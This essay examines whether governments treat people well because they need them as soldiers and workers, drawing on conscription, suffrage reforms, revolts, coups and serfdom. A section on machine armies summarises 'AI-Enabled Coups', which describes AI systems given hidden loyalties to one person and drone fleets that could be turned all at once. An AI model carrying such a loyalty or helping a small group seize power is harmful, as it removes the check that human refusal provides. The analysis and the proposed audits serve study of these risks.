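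Before railroads, the main obstacle to a bigger army was food. Soldiers could walk to a battlefield, but somebody had to cart their supplies, so armies mostly ate what they found on the way. Napoleon's armies moved fast partly because they would have starved if they had stayed in one place. Railroads removed that limit, and the telegraph let generals command much larger armies. France first used railroads on a large scale in war in 1859. After that year, the 13 great powers' wartime armies were on average two million men larger than before, and the share of the population in uniform was 2.1 percentage points higher. The French Revolution, which historians often credit with inventing the mass army, made no measurable difference across these countries.

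After 1970 the share fell back to about its level before 1859. Onorato and colleagues attribute this to missiles and guided bombs, which let a few people do damage from far away that used to take a large army. They are less sure of this explanation because great powers have fought few wars since 1970, and the countries that acquired cruise missiles may have differed in other ways. In *Cliometric Approaches to War*, however, Eloranta and Hoffman treat the French Revolutionary and Napoleonic Wars as a turning point in how countries fought. Both accounts could be right if those wars changed the style of fighting more than the share of people who took part.

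A country of 40 million people that mobilizes 1.7 percent of them needs 680,000 men, and recruiters can find most of those among the poor. If it mobilizes 10 percent, it needs four million, roughly half of its men of fighting age, so it has to take shopkeepers and lawyers as well as farmhands.

But governments usually draft armies on this scale rather than hire them, which lets them avoid paying what it would take to persuade people to serve. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick explained in 1883 that paying an army of millions market wages would require ruinous taxes. The draft is awkward for Andreski's theory, because people who can be forced to serve don't seem to have much bargaining power.

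Conscripts have some leverage, because drafting unwilling people is expensive. *Drafting the Great Army* (Rouanet and Piano 2023) describes draft evasion as the one major obstacle to Napoleon's system and shows that evasion rates varied with local geography. Margaret Levi, whose theory of taxation holds that people pay more willingly when their neighbors pay too, applied the same reasoning to military service. If that's right, a mass army most needs the rich to serve as well. Frenchmen could legally pay someone else to serve in their place until 1872. Russia made conscription universal in 1874, Italy in 1907 and Britain in 1916, meaning that they allowed no exemptions for property owners and no paid substitutes. So the first thing conscripts won was often an equal burden rather than a vote.

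### Votes for soldiers

Britain looks like the clearest case of soldiers earning the vote. Before the First World War, about 60 percent of British men could vote. Voters had to have lived in the same place for a year, so men who left home to fight or make shells could lose the vote. Few politicians wanted an election in which the soldiers had no say. In February 1918 Parliament gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, to servicemen from the age of 19, and to women over 30 who met a modest property test. The electorate grew from about 8 million to 21 million. Parliament also took the vote from most conscientious objectors for five years, which is hard to explain unless its members connected voting with fighting.

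But the government had begun drafting men two years earlier, when many of them could not vote, so it did not have to give them the vote first. Irishmen got the vote on the same terms, although the government never managed to impose the draft in Ireland. Many of the women who had worked in the shell factories did not get the vote, because they were under 30. Gratitude, fairness and party advantage probably mattered as much as military need.

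Canada's government came closer to trading rights directly for military support. To win a 1917 election over the draft, it gave the vote to the wives, mothers and sisters of men serving overseas, and took it from many citizens born in enemy countries. It rewarded the people most likely to support sending more men, which shows that the need for soldiers can lead a state to give rights to some people and take them from others.

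Sweden's case helps separate the effects of conscription from those of fighting, because the country stayed out of the First World War. It introduced general conscription in 1901, and campaigners for the vote took up the slogan "one man, one gun, one vote". In 1909 most men got a vote for the lower house of parliament, though not those who had failed to do their military service. The draft seems to have given the campaigners a strong argument, and conservatives an answer to the fear that the poor would vote irresponsibly. But it can't explain why women got the vote in the reforms of 1918 to 1921, which came after the German revolution frightened the Swedish right into concessions.

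All of this happened while these countries were becoming richer, more urban and more industrial. Boix, in *AI and Democracy*, attributes the rise of mass politics to industrialization, because it changed where people lived, what jobs they had and how well off they were. Conscription and factories came to most of Europe within a few decades of each other, so we can't tell from a handful of national histories how much each contributed.

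### Conscripts who got little or nothing

Tsarist Russia is a counterexample to the idea that states serve people because they need soldiers. It drafted men of every class from 1874 and mobilized around 15 million of them in the First World War. Russians had an elected parliament from 1906, but the tsar rewrote its election law the next year to favor landowners. Russians got equal votes only after he lost his throne.

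More than a million Indian soldiers served overseas in the same war. In 1917 the British government promised India gradual self-government, and in 1919 it let about 5 million people, roughly 2 percent of the population of British India, vote for provincial councils with limited powers. Retired soldiers were among them, so there was a link between service and votes, but it was very weak. In April 1919, before the reform, British officers had ordered Indian and Gurkha soldiers to fire on an unarmed crowd in Amritsar, killing 379 people by the official count.

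In French West Africa, what men received for military service depended on where they came from. The inhabitants of four coastal towns in Senegal could already elect a deputy to the French parliament. Their deputy, Blaise Diagne, obtained laws in 1915 and 1916 that let them serve in the regular French army and confirmed them as citizens. Recruiters took well over 100,000 men from the rest of the region, often by force, and France didn't offer them citizenship on those terms. Both groups were useful to France, but the townsmen had a representative who could demand rights in return for their service.

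Onorato and colleagues distinguish how equal people's rights are from how extensive they are, which explains some of these cases. A state that mobilizes everyone tends to give them equal rights, but those rights may be limited. In China in the 1940s, the Communists' soldiers fought after land reform had abolished the landlords' privileges. They gained equality with their former superiors but no say over the party. Andreski's theory also concerns the gap between ranks, so it can be consistent with the Chinese case, which is much harder to reconcile with the claim that mass armies lead to democracy.

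Governments have also recruited foreign soldiers instead of relying on their own people. About half of the Dutch army in the early seventeenth century was foreign, as were more than four-fifths of the troops under Swedish command in several battles late in the Thirty Years' War. Hiring foreigners let countries with few people field large armies as long as they had the money. An army of machines would let any government that could afford it do the same. The government would still need taxes or loans, but it would not need people who consent to serve as soldiers.

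### After the mass army

People won the vote partly because governments needed them as soldiers, but in Britain and the United States they have kept it since the draft ended. Britain stopped drafting men in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither took the vote from anyone. Americans had lowered the voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, after a campaign with the slogan "old enough to fight, old enough to vote", and 18-year-olds can still vote. This suggests that, at least over half a century, the vote doesn't depend only on governments needing soldiers.

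The declining need for soldiers may have made incomes less equal. During the mass wars of the twentieth century, the share of income going to the top fell substantially, as the economists Anthony Atkinson and Thomas Piketty documented, and taxes on the rich rose, as Scheve and Stasavage found in earlier research. Top rates of income tax then fell steeply in Britain and the United States in the 1980s, and inequality rose. Andreski's theory predicts this, but foreign competition, weaker unions and a change of political fashion could also explain it. Both governments also still depend on people as workers and taxpayers, so this period tests only what happens when they need fewer soldiers.

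### Competition between states

Nineteenth-century governments built mass armies because their neighbors did, not because the armies would be good for peasants. Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe generalize this point in "Anarchy as Architect" (International Studies Quarterly, 2024). In international relations, *anarchy* means the absence of any authority above states. Without one, a state that adopts a more effective way of organizing itself can threaten the others, which have to copy it or risk defeat. Competition therefore favors the most effective form of rule, and new technology can change which form that is. Governments that treat citizens well have an advantage if the most effective army consists of millions of willing citizens, but they may have none if it consists of machines.

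In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe responded to the old saying that technology opens a door but doesn't make anyone go through it. He said that "it's military economic competition that forces us through."

Some historical evidence supports this idea. Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional Selection in International Relations*, argues that sovereign states with clear borders had competitive advantages over Europe's other forms of organization, partly because they standardized things like weights and measures, which brought economic gains that helped them fight wars. *Technological Change and the International System* finds that over the past two hundred years, countries adopted new technology faster when power was spread among more rivals, and links this to leaders' fear of attack or coercion.

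According to *War, Interaction Capacity, and the Structures of State Systems*, competition between states speeds up centralization only where rulers already have reasons to govern directly. Elsewhere it produces larger but looser empires. The paper also questions Charles Tilly's claim that foreign wars drive rulers to extract more from their subjects, because rulers who face rivals at home try to extract as much as they can anyway. This matters for any plan to stop an arms race by treaty, because a dictator who is afraid of his own generals would want an obedient robot army even if he had no foreign enemies.

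### When soldiers refuse

The tsar never gave his conscripts equal votes, but they did bring him down. On February 26, 1917, by the old Russian calendar, soldiers in Petrograd, the capital, shot into crowds that had been demanding bread for days. The next morning, a unit of the Volynsky regiment that had done some of the shooting refused to go out again. Its men killed their commander and went to persuade the neighboring barracks to join them. Most of the garrison had changed sides by nightfall, and the tsar abdicated within the week. Many of these soldiers were recent conscripts with families much like those in the crowd.

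Kulveit and colleagues argue that there is always a limit to how much a government can harm the population from which it draws its soldiers and police. If it does too much harm, they may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual officers can also refuse a particular order, and this restraint doesn't require a mass army, as the failed coup in Moscow in August 1991 illustrates.

On August 19 a group of senior Soviet officials, including the defense minister and the head of the KGB, the security service, declared a state of emergency. They confined the president, Mikhail Gorbachev, to his holiday house in Crimea and sent tanks into Moscow. Formally, they commanded nearly every armed man in the country. But they failed to arrest Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of Russia, then one of the Soviet republics. He went to the Russian parliament building, climbed on a tank and called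 on soldiers to disobey. Tens of thousands of people gathered around the building, and a few tank crews joined them in defending it.

The plotters planned to storm the building on the second night and gave the job to the KGB's Alpha Group, a small elite unit that had carried out dangerous missions before and could almost certainly have taken it. Its officers looked at the crowd, concluded that they would have to kill hundreds of people, and after talking it over refused to go in. Senior commanders in the paratroops and the air force were also stalling or refusing. Three young men died that night in a clash with armored vehicles some distance away. By morning the defense minister was pulling the troops out, and the coup was over.

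It remains unclear how firm the order to attack was, and the men who later said they had refused it had a strong incentive to say so. Still, the plotters had the weapons and the rank but lacked people who would use the weapons.

A bit of arithmetic shows why this is a serious obstacle for anyone planning a coup. Suppose a plot needs ten units, and each commander has a 90 percent chance of obeying, whatever the others do. All ten then obey only about 35 percent of the time:

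$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

If each unit were 99.9 percent reliable, the figure would be 99 percent. Real commanders try to guess what the others will do instead of deciding independently, which is why a coup can look unstoppable in the morning and collapse by evening.

Refusing an order often fails to stop it from being carried out. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the Chinese army's 38th Group Army, would not lead it against the protesters in Beijing. The authorities imprisoned him and put others in charge, and the 38th went in and killed civilians. In Emerson's terms, Xu was like a miner who complains alone, because the party could easily replace him. Rulers have also long known to use troops from another province, and the soldiers who fired when ordered at Amritsar had been recruited far from the people they shot.

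### Machines that obey

In a 2014 Quartz essay on drones, the economist Noah Smith argued that guns had for several centuries made large numbers of ordinary people militarily important, so rulers had to take their opinions into account. He argued that this would end once robots could fight more cheaply than human infantry. Stalin and Mao still needed millions of people to go along with them, but in his view the owners of robot armies could ignore public opinion permanently.

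Smith's condition is about cost, and nobody had met it by 2025. Drones caused a large part of the casualties in the war in Ukraine, but both armies still needed infantry to hold ground and were struggling to find enough. Drones also needed pilots, mechanics and factory workers. If fewer people do more important jobs, each could have more leverage, as the anthracite miners did, at least until machines do those jobs too.

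*Tearing at the Seams?*, a review of theories about why democracies arose and lasted, puts less weight on weapons than Smith does. It concludes that automated labor and rising inequality threaten democracy most, while automated armies and cheaper repression contribute by giving autocrats a disproportionate advantage. This ranking is plausible for a slow decline, but the army matters far more in a sudden seizure of power.

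Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar take up the sudden kind in "AI-Enabled Coups", which the research organization Forethought published in 2025. They start from the fact that Moscow's plotters ran into, that a small group can't seize a country without the cooperation of many other people. AI could remove that obstacle in three ways:

- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to them personally and not to the law.
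- Someone could build a secret loyalty into AI systems that many institutions use, so that they seem normal until he needs them.
- A few people could get exclusive access to AI that is very good at designing weapons, planning or hacking.

A hidden loyalty built into drones has no good equivalent among human soldiers. Ten battalions have ten commanders with their own consciences and ambitions, but ten thousand drones may run the same software, so a single change could turn them all at once. If engineers can build in loyalty to one man, they can also build in refusal of unlawful orders, and the drones would refuse more reliably than the Petrograd garrison, which shot people one day and mutinied the next. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI developers and governments to adopt such rules, audit systems for hidden loyalties, and keep powerful capabilities out of the hands of any single group.

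A ruler would hardly pay extra for a drone that might refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI systems, if rulers can control them, don't build power bases of their own or challenge authority out of conviction, which to a ruler is a reason to buy them. A legislature might insist on drones that can refuse, if it still controlled the budget. The time to write such rules is while armies are still mostly human, because a parliament that wants to restrain the executive can for now count on soldiers to take its side.

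### Rules on human involvement

The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, last revised in 2023, requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each strike. The UN secretary-general has called for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. Parties to the main convention on inhumane weapons have spent years discussing what such a treaty might contain, and are due to review the results in November 2026.

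Meanwhile, a supplier has refused an order. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its ban on the Defense Department using its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department declared the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic went to court. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department almost immediately and said it contained similar principles. A company can refuse, but a state can replace it more easily than a whole army, just as it can replace a single general like Xu.

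Most of these rules are meant to ensure that somebody checks the target and can answer for a mistake. One officer who approves a thousand drone strikes from a screen would satisfy many versions of a human-control rule, and he might do the job conscientiously. But a ruler would then need only that officer's cooperation, whereas the plotters in Moscow needed thousands of people to cooperate.

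## Whether strikes and revolts won people their rights

The Moscow coup failed partly because a crowd had gathered at the parliament building and officers would not kill the people in it. If Muscovites had stayed at home, Alpha Group could have taken the building without a massacre, and its officers would probably have obeyed. Many historians and economists think ordinary people won the vote in a similar way, by becoming dangerous or expensive to ignore. If they are right, it matters a lot whether people whose work nobody needs could still make themselves dangerous or expensive to ignore.

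### Why the rich would hand over the vote

Wealthy men controlled most European parliaments in the early nineteenth century. Over the next hundred years they let poorer men vote, even though they expected those men to tax them. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, whose theory Garfinkel applied to AI, explain this by fear of revolution. Elites could instead have handed out money and kept control of parliament. But Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that the poor knew such payments would stop once the danger passed, so the payments might not have prevented a revolt.

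Suppose a country's income is 100 a year and the poor majority receives 30. In some years, perhaps after a lost war or a slump, the poor have a chance to revolt. A revolt permanently reduces income to 60 a year, all of which goes to the poor. They will therefore revolt at the first opportunity unless they expect to get at least 60 a year without revolting.

Suppose also that taxes can raise the poor's income to at most 70, because beyond that point the rich would hide their wealth. The rich can promise 70 a year while the poor are threatening to revolt. Once the threat passes, nothing makes the rich pay, and the poor go back to 30. If the poor are able to revolt in a fraction $q$ of all years, the promise gives them an average income of $30 + 40q$ a year.

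| Years in which the poor could revolt | What the promise is worth | Do the poor accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 34 | No |
| 1 in 2 | 50 | No |
| 3 in 4 | 60 | Just |
| 9 in 10 | 66 | Yes |

When chances to revolt are rare, only the vote will satisfy the poor, because it lets them set taxes themselves and receive 70 every year. The rich keep only 30, but that is more than a revolution would leave them.

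A working class that is always ready to revolt may therefore be less likely to get the vote, because the rich can't safely stop redistributing income to it. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains what happened in Germany, which had the strongest socialist party in Europe. Bismarck responded to it with one of the first welfare states. German men could vote for the national parliament, but it couldn't appoint ministers. Britain and France had weaker labor movements and extended the vote sooner.

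The theory also bears on whether people could keep the vote once nobody needed their labor. In this account, the vote is valuable to the poor because it outlasts the threat that won it. But Acemoglu and Robinson get this result by assuming that an elite can't take the vote back. They reasonably argue that this is hard to do once parties exist, but it happened in France. Parisian workers forced France's new leaders to accept votes for all men in 1848. Two years later, when the streets were quiet, parliament took the vote from 2.8 million men.

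### The price of peace

Every revolution in the example succeeds, as it does in the 2000 article. In a later book, Acemoglu and Robinson make the elite's choice depend on the cost of repression as well. Suppose a revolt succeeds with probability $p$, and the poor end up with nothing if it fails. It is then worth $60p$ to them on average, and it pays only if that is more than the 30 they already have:

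$$60p > 30, \quad \text{so} \quad p > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

If the police and army can push the chance of success below one half, the rich don't have to concede anything.

If the poor could revolt every other year, temporary payments would be worth 50 to them. That isn't enough to prevent a revolt that is certain to succeed, but it is enough once the chance of success falls below five in six. When the chance is between one half and five in six, the government can offer payments instead of the vote. A government that was gradually getting better at repression could therefore stop offering political rights well before it stopped offering money.

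Surveillance and armed machines would presumably lower $p$, the chance that a revolt succeeds. But if machines also took people's wages, people would have less to lose. If the poor received 6 instead of 30, a revolt with one chance in ten would be worth as much to them as keeping quiet. The rich would then have to pay them $60p$ for peace, which would fall as policing improved. In a very rich country that might be enough to live on decently, but people's income would depend on how much of a threat they posed.

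The example treats the poor as one person who calmly compares gambles. Most real people won't risk their lives on even odds, and each would rather leave the revolt to others, so revolts are rarer than the arithmetic implies. Anger makes revolts more common, and so does the belief that everyone else is about to join.

### Machine breakers and the Reform Act

Earl Grey, the British prime minister, told the House of Lords in November 1830 that he wanted reform "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Landless farmworkers were then rioting across southern England. Harvests were bad, pay was low, and threshing machines were taking their work. They smashed the machines, burned haystacks and extorted money. Farmers received threatening letters, often signed by a mythical Captain Swing.

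The riots fell between the general elections of 1830 and 1831, and the second was in effect a referendum on Grey's reform bill. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, used this timing to test whether fear changed votes. They mapped 2,818 riots, counted how many took place within 10 kilometers of each of England's 244 constituencies, and compared the 1831 results with earlier elections. Each additional riot within that distance raised the share of seats that went to reformers by 0.47 percentage points, while riots more than 50 kilometers away made no clear difference. Places that later had riots did not favor reformers in the 1830 election, as they might have if rioters had simply come from reform-minded districts.

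The size of the effect is less certain. The reformers' share of seats rose from 42.9 percent to 56.6 percent between the two elections. Aidt and Franck credit the riots with about half of the rise, but their figure for the average constituency, 5.2 points, is closer to two-fifths. The riots spread along the roads from Sevenoaks in Kent, so Aidt and Franck also used travel time from there to predict how many riots a place had for reasons unrelated to its politics. Estimates from this method and from matching similar constituencies are two to five times larger.

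But the farmworkers who rioted didn't get the vote. Their riots frightened voters into sharing power with shopkeepers, and the Reform Act of 1832 gave the vote to men with a certain amount of property. This raised the electorate from 2 or 3 percent of the English population to between 4 and 6 percent. Troops put down the riots, and the courts had 19 men hanged and sent nearly 500 to Australia. The rioters may have had more success against threshing machines, since the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé judged that the machines never returned on the old scale.

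The English laborers' unrest of 1830 fits poorly with a simple version of the premise that states serve people because they depend on their labor. Laborers had bargained well when they were scarce, as after the plague, but by 1830 there were too many of them and machines were replacing them. They still influenced an election because they were dangerous. People don't need jobs to be dangerous, though it helps if their opponents have only human soldiers and property that burns easily, such as haystacks.

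In a later study, *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, Aidt and Franck examined how members of parliament voted on March 22, 1831, when the bill survived by 302 votes to 301. Rural riots had no effect on how members voted. Violence in cities had some effect, but petitions and peaceful meetings had more. Members whose counties stood to gain seats were also more likely to vote yes. Most members didn't live in the places they represented, which may be why the rural riots influenced voters there but not the members themselves. Aidt and Franck estimate that the bill would have failed if the urban unrest, the peaceful campaign or the members' self-interest had been missing. That is plausible given the one-vote margin, and it means that no single cause was enough to save the bill.

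### Whose protests succeed

Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig (2019), in *Who Revolts?*, collected data on who took part in mass movements against governments around the world between 1900 and 2006. Movements dominated by industrial workers led to democracy more often than other movements did, and democracy was also less likely where there was no mass movement. The result held up when they allowed for other explanations. The evidence for urban middle-class movements was mixed.

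Peasant movements rarely brought democracy. In a summary for the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), the same researchers contrast two Arab Spring countries. Tunisia's coalition included organized labor, and its transition at first succeeded. Egypt's movement drew mainly on urban middle-class professionals, and the country soon had a military ruler again.

This fits the example of the miners of 1902, because factory workers can also stop production together, while peasants who stop work mostly go hungry themselves. But factory workers also live close to one another and to the government, and they have unions that can hold a coalition together after the ruler falls. The study doesn't show which of these matters most. Automation would destroy the power to stop production, but people without jobs might keep some of the power that comes from unions and crowded cities. The industrial working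 class was already shrinking in rich countries long before AI, and Jacobin's *Is Democracy Doomed?* (2019) raises the question of whether democracy will suffer as a result.

Other groups have mattered too. Kurzman and Leahey (2004) found in *Intellectuals and Democratization* that between 1989 and 1996, countries where more adults had higher education moved further toward democracy. They also found significant effects for their measures of the working class and the middle class.

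Drought offers another test, because political movements don't cause it. Naked Capitalism's *Democracy and the Threat of Revolution* (2015) describes research in Africa showing that riots brought on by drought raised the probability of democratic change by 16.7 percentage points. Droughts also reduce government revenue, which may explain part of the effect. The rioters were mostly people in distress, not workers shutting down an essential industry, so their ability to frighten a government probably didn't depend on being able to strike.

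### Coal and the strike for the vote

Timothy Mitchell, a political theorist at Columbia University, thinks the kind of work matters a lot. In *Carbon Democracy* (2011), he argues that coal made mass democracy possible in Europe and North America. Nearly all of an industrial country's energy came from a few coalfields and traveled along a few railways and canals. Large numbers of men had to cut, load and move the coal, and the cutters worked underground, out of their managers' sight. By striking together, miners, railwaymen and dockers could shut down a country within weeks. Mitchell says they used this power to win the vote, unions and social insurance.

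Oil needed fewer workers than coal, and they worked above ground under closer supervision. Pumps and pipelines moved it, and tankers could change course if one port went on strike. Mitchell argues that governments and companies moved Europe from coal to oil after the Second World War partly to weaken the miners. An AI economy would be more like oil than coal in this respect. It would have chokepoints too, such as chip factories and power lines, but few people work at them.

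A general strike helped win Belgian men the vote in 1893. Only about 137,000 men could vote in the early 1890s. In April 1893 parliament, which was already revising the constitution, rejected votes for all men, and the Belgian Workers' Party called a general strike. Perhaps 200,000 people stopped work, many of them in the coalfields, and soldiers and civic guards shot demonstrators in several towns. Within a week parliament reversed its decision. All men over 25 got a vote, but fathers with property and men with education got up to two more.

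The Belgian strikers had multiplied the electorate by ten, and the governing Catholic party won 104 of the 152 seats at the next election. In 1902 the socialists called another general strike, this time for equal votes. About 300,000 people took part, the civic guard killed several people in Leuven, and parliament refused the demand. A larger, peaceful strike in 1913 won a promise to study the question. Men did not vote on equal terms until 1919, after the First World War.

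Belgian workers went on strike for voting rights in 1893 and 1902, but only the first strike succeeded. Belgium needed its miners as much in 1902 as in 1893, so their economic importance can't explain the difference. In 1893 parliament was divided and had to settle on some new voting rule, whereas in 1902 the ruling party had a safe majority and nothing to gain from conceding. The power to strike gave workers a chance to win the vote, but whether they got it depended on the political situation in parliament.

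### Votes that nobody was frightened into giving

Other economists think elites sometimes extended the vote because they wanted to. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico (2004), in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, start with how politicians bought support when few people could vote. In an imaginary town with 20 voters, 15 never switch parties, so the parties spend £1,000 bidding for the other five, at £200 each. A sewer for the same money would be worth £20 to every resident, but a party that offered it would lose those five voters to a rival offering £200.

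If the town has 1,000 voters and 250 are undecided, the same £1,000 comes to only £4 each, and the candidate who promises a sewer wins. Of the original 20 voters, 15 gain from the reform, so a majority of the elite should support it even without a riot. Lizzeri and Persico think something like this happened in Britain, where crowded and filthy cities made public works more valuable. It would also explain why the votes of 1831 showed signs of self-interest.

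On this account, the poor gained the vote because politicians were bad at serving even most of the rich. A government of AI systems that delivered clean water without elections would remove that reason for extending the vote, but so would many other improvements in administration. The reason has little to do with whether anyone needs the poor to work.

Ben Ansell and David Samuels (2014) doubt that the poor were the main actors. In *Inequality and Democratization*, they argue that the push came from newly rich and middle-class groups who had no political power and feared that the old elite would use the state to take their money. The 1832 Reform Act fits this argument well, since it gave property owners the vote. It is less clear how the argument explains reforms that reached miners. Acemoglu and Robinson report that most of Britain's middle class didn't want workers to vote, but that in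 1867, after riots in Hyde Park, parliament still raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.5 million.

A third possibility is that politicians extended the vote to help their own party. Benjamin Disraeli, the Conservative who steered the 1867 reform through parliament, may have hoped that grateful workers would vote for him. But the reform expanded the electorate by 145 percent in the towns and only 45 percent in the countryside, where his party was strong, and he lost the next election.

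If the poor forced their way into politics to tax the rich, taxes should have risen and inequality fallen afterwards. In Britain, taxes rose from 8 percent of national product in 1867 to 19 percent in 1927, though the First World War came in between. *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality* (Acemoglu, Naidu, Restrepo and Robinson, 2013) found that, across many countries, democracy raised tax revenue but had no reliable effect on inequality. This gives some support to Ansell and Samuels.

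The largest gap in the theory is women's suffrage. Acemoglu and Robinson concede that the British campaign for women's votes never threatened a revolution, even though it included bombing a minister's house. They attribute the reform mostly to changing values, and say values could prevail because women's votes would not move much money from rich to poor. So by their own account, about half of all adults got the vote largely because enough people came to think it was right. That is a serious problem for the view that institutions serve people only when they have to, though women's work also mattered to these economies.

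### Schools as a response to revolt

Kulveit and colleagues give public schooling as an example of something governments provided because they depended on their citizens. They cite the political scientist Agustina Paglayan's *Education or Indoctrination?* (2022), but she makes a different argument, as the title suggests.

Paglayan found that primary schooling in Europe and Latin America tended to expand after civil wars. She looked closely at Chile, where the government defeated a rebellion in 1859 and then built schools in the provinces that had rebelled. She argues that it built them to teach the children of rebels to obey, not as a concession.

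Paglayan's findings support the idea that governments depend on their people, because a government that could ignore its people would have no reason to train them. But the government needed their obedience more than their skills. Children who learned to read still benefited, and some probably read things the government disapproved of. If a government could get the same obedience through cheap surveillance or persuasive software, her account suggests it would lose one reason to build schools, even if the economy still needed workers.

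Acemoglu and Robinson treat schooling as one of the things the poor gained by voting. That is plausible for Britain, where the share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40 percent in 1870 to 100 percent in 1900. Their French figures fit less well, since primary enrollment rose from 51 percent to 68 percent under Napoleon III, who had seized power in a coup.

Kulveit and colleagues explain South Korea and Taiwan by stressing schooling and the rule of law, while Acemoglu and Robinson point to land reform. Around 1949, the reform redistributed half of the farmland in South Korea and a quarter in Taiwan, because the governments feared that communists would win over the villages. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that it made both countries more equal, which reduced unrest and probably delayed democracy. Both accounts could be partly right, since a government can reduce unrest through land reform while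 educating its future opponents.

### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that the forecast in *Gradual Disempowerment*, in which people quietly lose their influence, looks incomplete because people have so often fought back. He says Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out feedback that slows or reverses a trend, which reduces ordinary people to onlookers. He cites the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing rioters as evidence that disruptive technology repeatedly produces organized revolt.

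Jedlička expects a split between people who live off the AI industry and people who have lost jobs or independence to it. The second group could be more formidable than the Luddites, because many of its members would be skilled professionals who know how to organize, but its opponents would have more money. He doesn't predict who would win, and he thinks the outcome would vary by country.

Kulveit and colleagues do address revolution, which they call humanity's last resort. They say a state with advanced AI could predict unrest and shut it down before it did any harm, and they expect unions to lose their leverage once employers can use AI instead. So they could answer Jedlička that resistance has worked while rulers needed people to mine coal and fight, and that his examples come from that period. In the worked example, they are predicting that $p$ will fall below one half. Jedlička concedes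 part of this, writing that a suppressed revolt may strengthen the existing order and delay change for decades.

His idea of a *social singularity* is a better reply. He means a break in society caused by people expecting very powerful AI, before anyone has built it. People who fear they will stop being useful could strike, vote for limits or refuse to adopt the technology before that happens, and so prevent it. *Gradual Disempowerment* does not rule this out. But if pay rises until shortly before it collapses, as in Korinek and Suh's simulations, few people may see a reason to strike in time.

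Striking workers have won protections against AI on a small scale. In 2023 American film and television writers struck for 148 days, partly over AI, which had so far taken very little of their work. The studios agreed not to make writers use AI and not to treat what it produced as a writer's original material. They agreed because they still couldn't make their shows without the writers. If the writers had waited until software could do their job, striking would have put no pressure on the studios.

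## People who were needed but not served, and served but not needed

Hollywood studios needed the writers who struck in 2023, and the law let those writers stop work. For much of history, people whose labor the powerful needed had no right to stop. Planters needed slaves to grow sugar, and Russian nobles needed serfs to live as nobles, but the slaves and serfs got neither votes nor protection in return. Today, by contrast, governments pay pensions to many millions of people who will never work again.

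The strongest version of the dependence premise says that institutions serve people "only because" they need them. This makes need a *necessary condition* of good treatment, so people whom nobody needs are never treated well. Someone might also think that need is a *sufficient condition*, so that the powerful treat everyone they need well. Both ideas can be tested against real groups.

| | Treated well | Treated badly |
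|---|---|---|
| The powerful needed their work | English farmworkers around 1400 | Russian serfs, enslaved Africans in the Americas |
| The powerful didn't need their work | Pensioners, disabled people, Africans whom the British navy freed from slave ships | The Cherokee of Georgia in the 1830s |

Anyone in the top right, needed but not served, would show that being needed is not sufficient for being served, and anyone in the bottom left, served but not needed, would show that it is not necessary. There are candidates for both, though it is harder to be sure that the people in the bottom left belong there.

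### Why scarce workers can lose their freedom

The economist Evsey Domar argued in *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970) that a shortage of workers, which ought to be good for them, can also be a reason to enslave them. He starts with a country that has plenty of good land and where farming takes little equipment. If a family farming for itself grows 100 sacks of grain a year and can live on 50, a landowner who wants to hire that family has to pay it about 100 sacks, because otherwise it will farm on its own. That leaves him with nothing, however much land he owns.

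Domar concludes that of free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work, "any two elements but never all three can exist simultaneously." The American North had free land and free farmers, so it had few great estates. A government with free land that wants a landowning class can forbid the peasants to leave. Landowners then stop bidding against one another for labor, and each can take up to 50 sacks a year from every family. In Emerson's terms, the landowners depend heavily on the peasants, but the law has removed the peasants' alternatives.

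Domar took the idea from the historian Vasily Klyuchevsky's account of Russia, where peasants were free in 1550 and serfs a century later. Moscow was at war with Poland-Lithuania or Sweden for 50 of the 103 years after 1492 and could not pay its armies out of taxes, so it gave its soldiers estates to live off. Then the conquest of the Volga, which began in 1552, opened better land to the southeast. Peasants went there to escape high taxes, Ivan the Terrible's persecutions and Tatar raids, and the soldiers' estates ran short of workers. Great nobles could attract peasants by offering protection and privileges, so they favored free movement. The soldiers could not compete, and the government gradually took away the peasants' freedom to move for the soldiers' benefit.

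Matranga and Natkhov, in *All Along the Watchtower* (2025), trace the same process on Russia's southern frontier, where the state gave land to soldiers who guarded against nomadic raids. The soldiers couldn't farm while on duty, and they couldn't attract workers because the state had chosen the land for its defensive value. The long conflict gave the soldiers political influence, and Matranga and Natkhov argue that serfdom consolidated under pressure from them. The Russian state served the soldiers it needed by giving them control over peasants it also needed, which complicates the idea that states serve people because they need soldiers.

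Domar also asks when an owner would let his serfs go. Free workers usually produce more than serfs, but they cost more. If $P_f$ and $P_s$ are what a free worker and a serf produce, and $W_f$ and $W_s$ are what they cost, the owner does better with free workers only if

$$P_f - P_s > W_f - W_s$$

Here is the choice with made-up numbers, in sacks of grain per family.

| | Free family produces | Its wage | Owner keeps | Serf family produces | Its upkeep | Owner keeps |
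|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of empty land | 100 | 100 | 0 | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| Crowded land | 90 | 55 | 35 | 72 | 50 | 22 |

When land is plentiful, the country would produce more with free workers, but the landowner would lose his income, so he keeps his serfs. When land is crowded, so many people want work that wages fall almost to what a family needs to live. Domar writes that the serfs then become free "provided they stay poor," since the landowner gains by freeing them and hiring whoever is cheapest.

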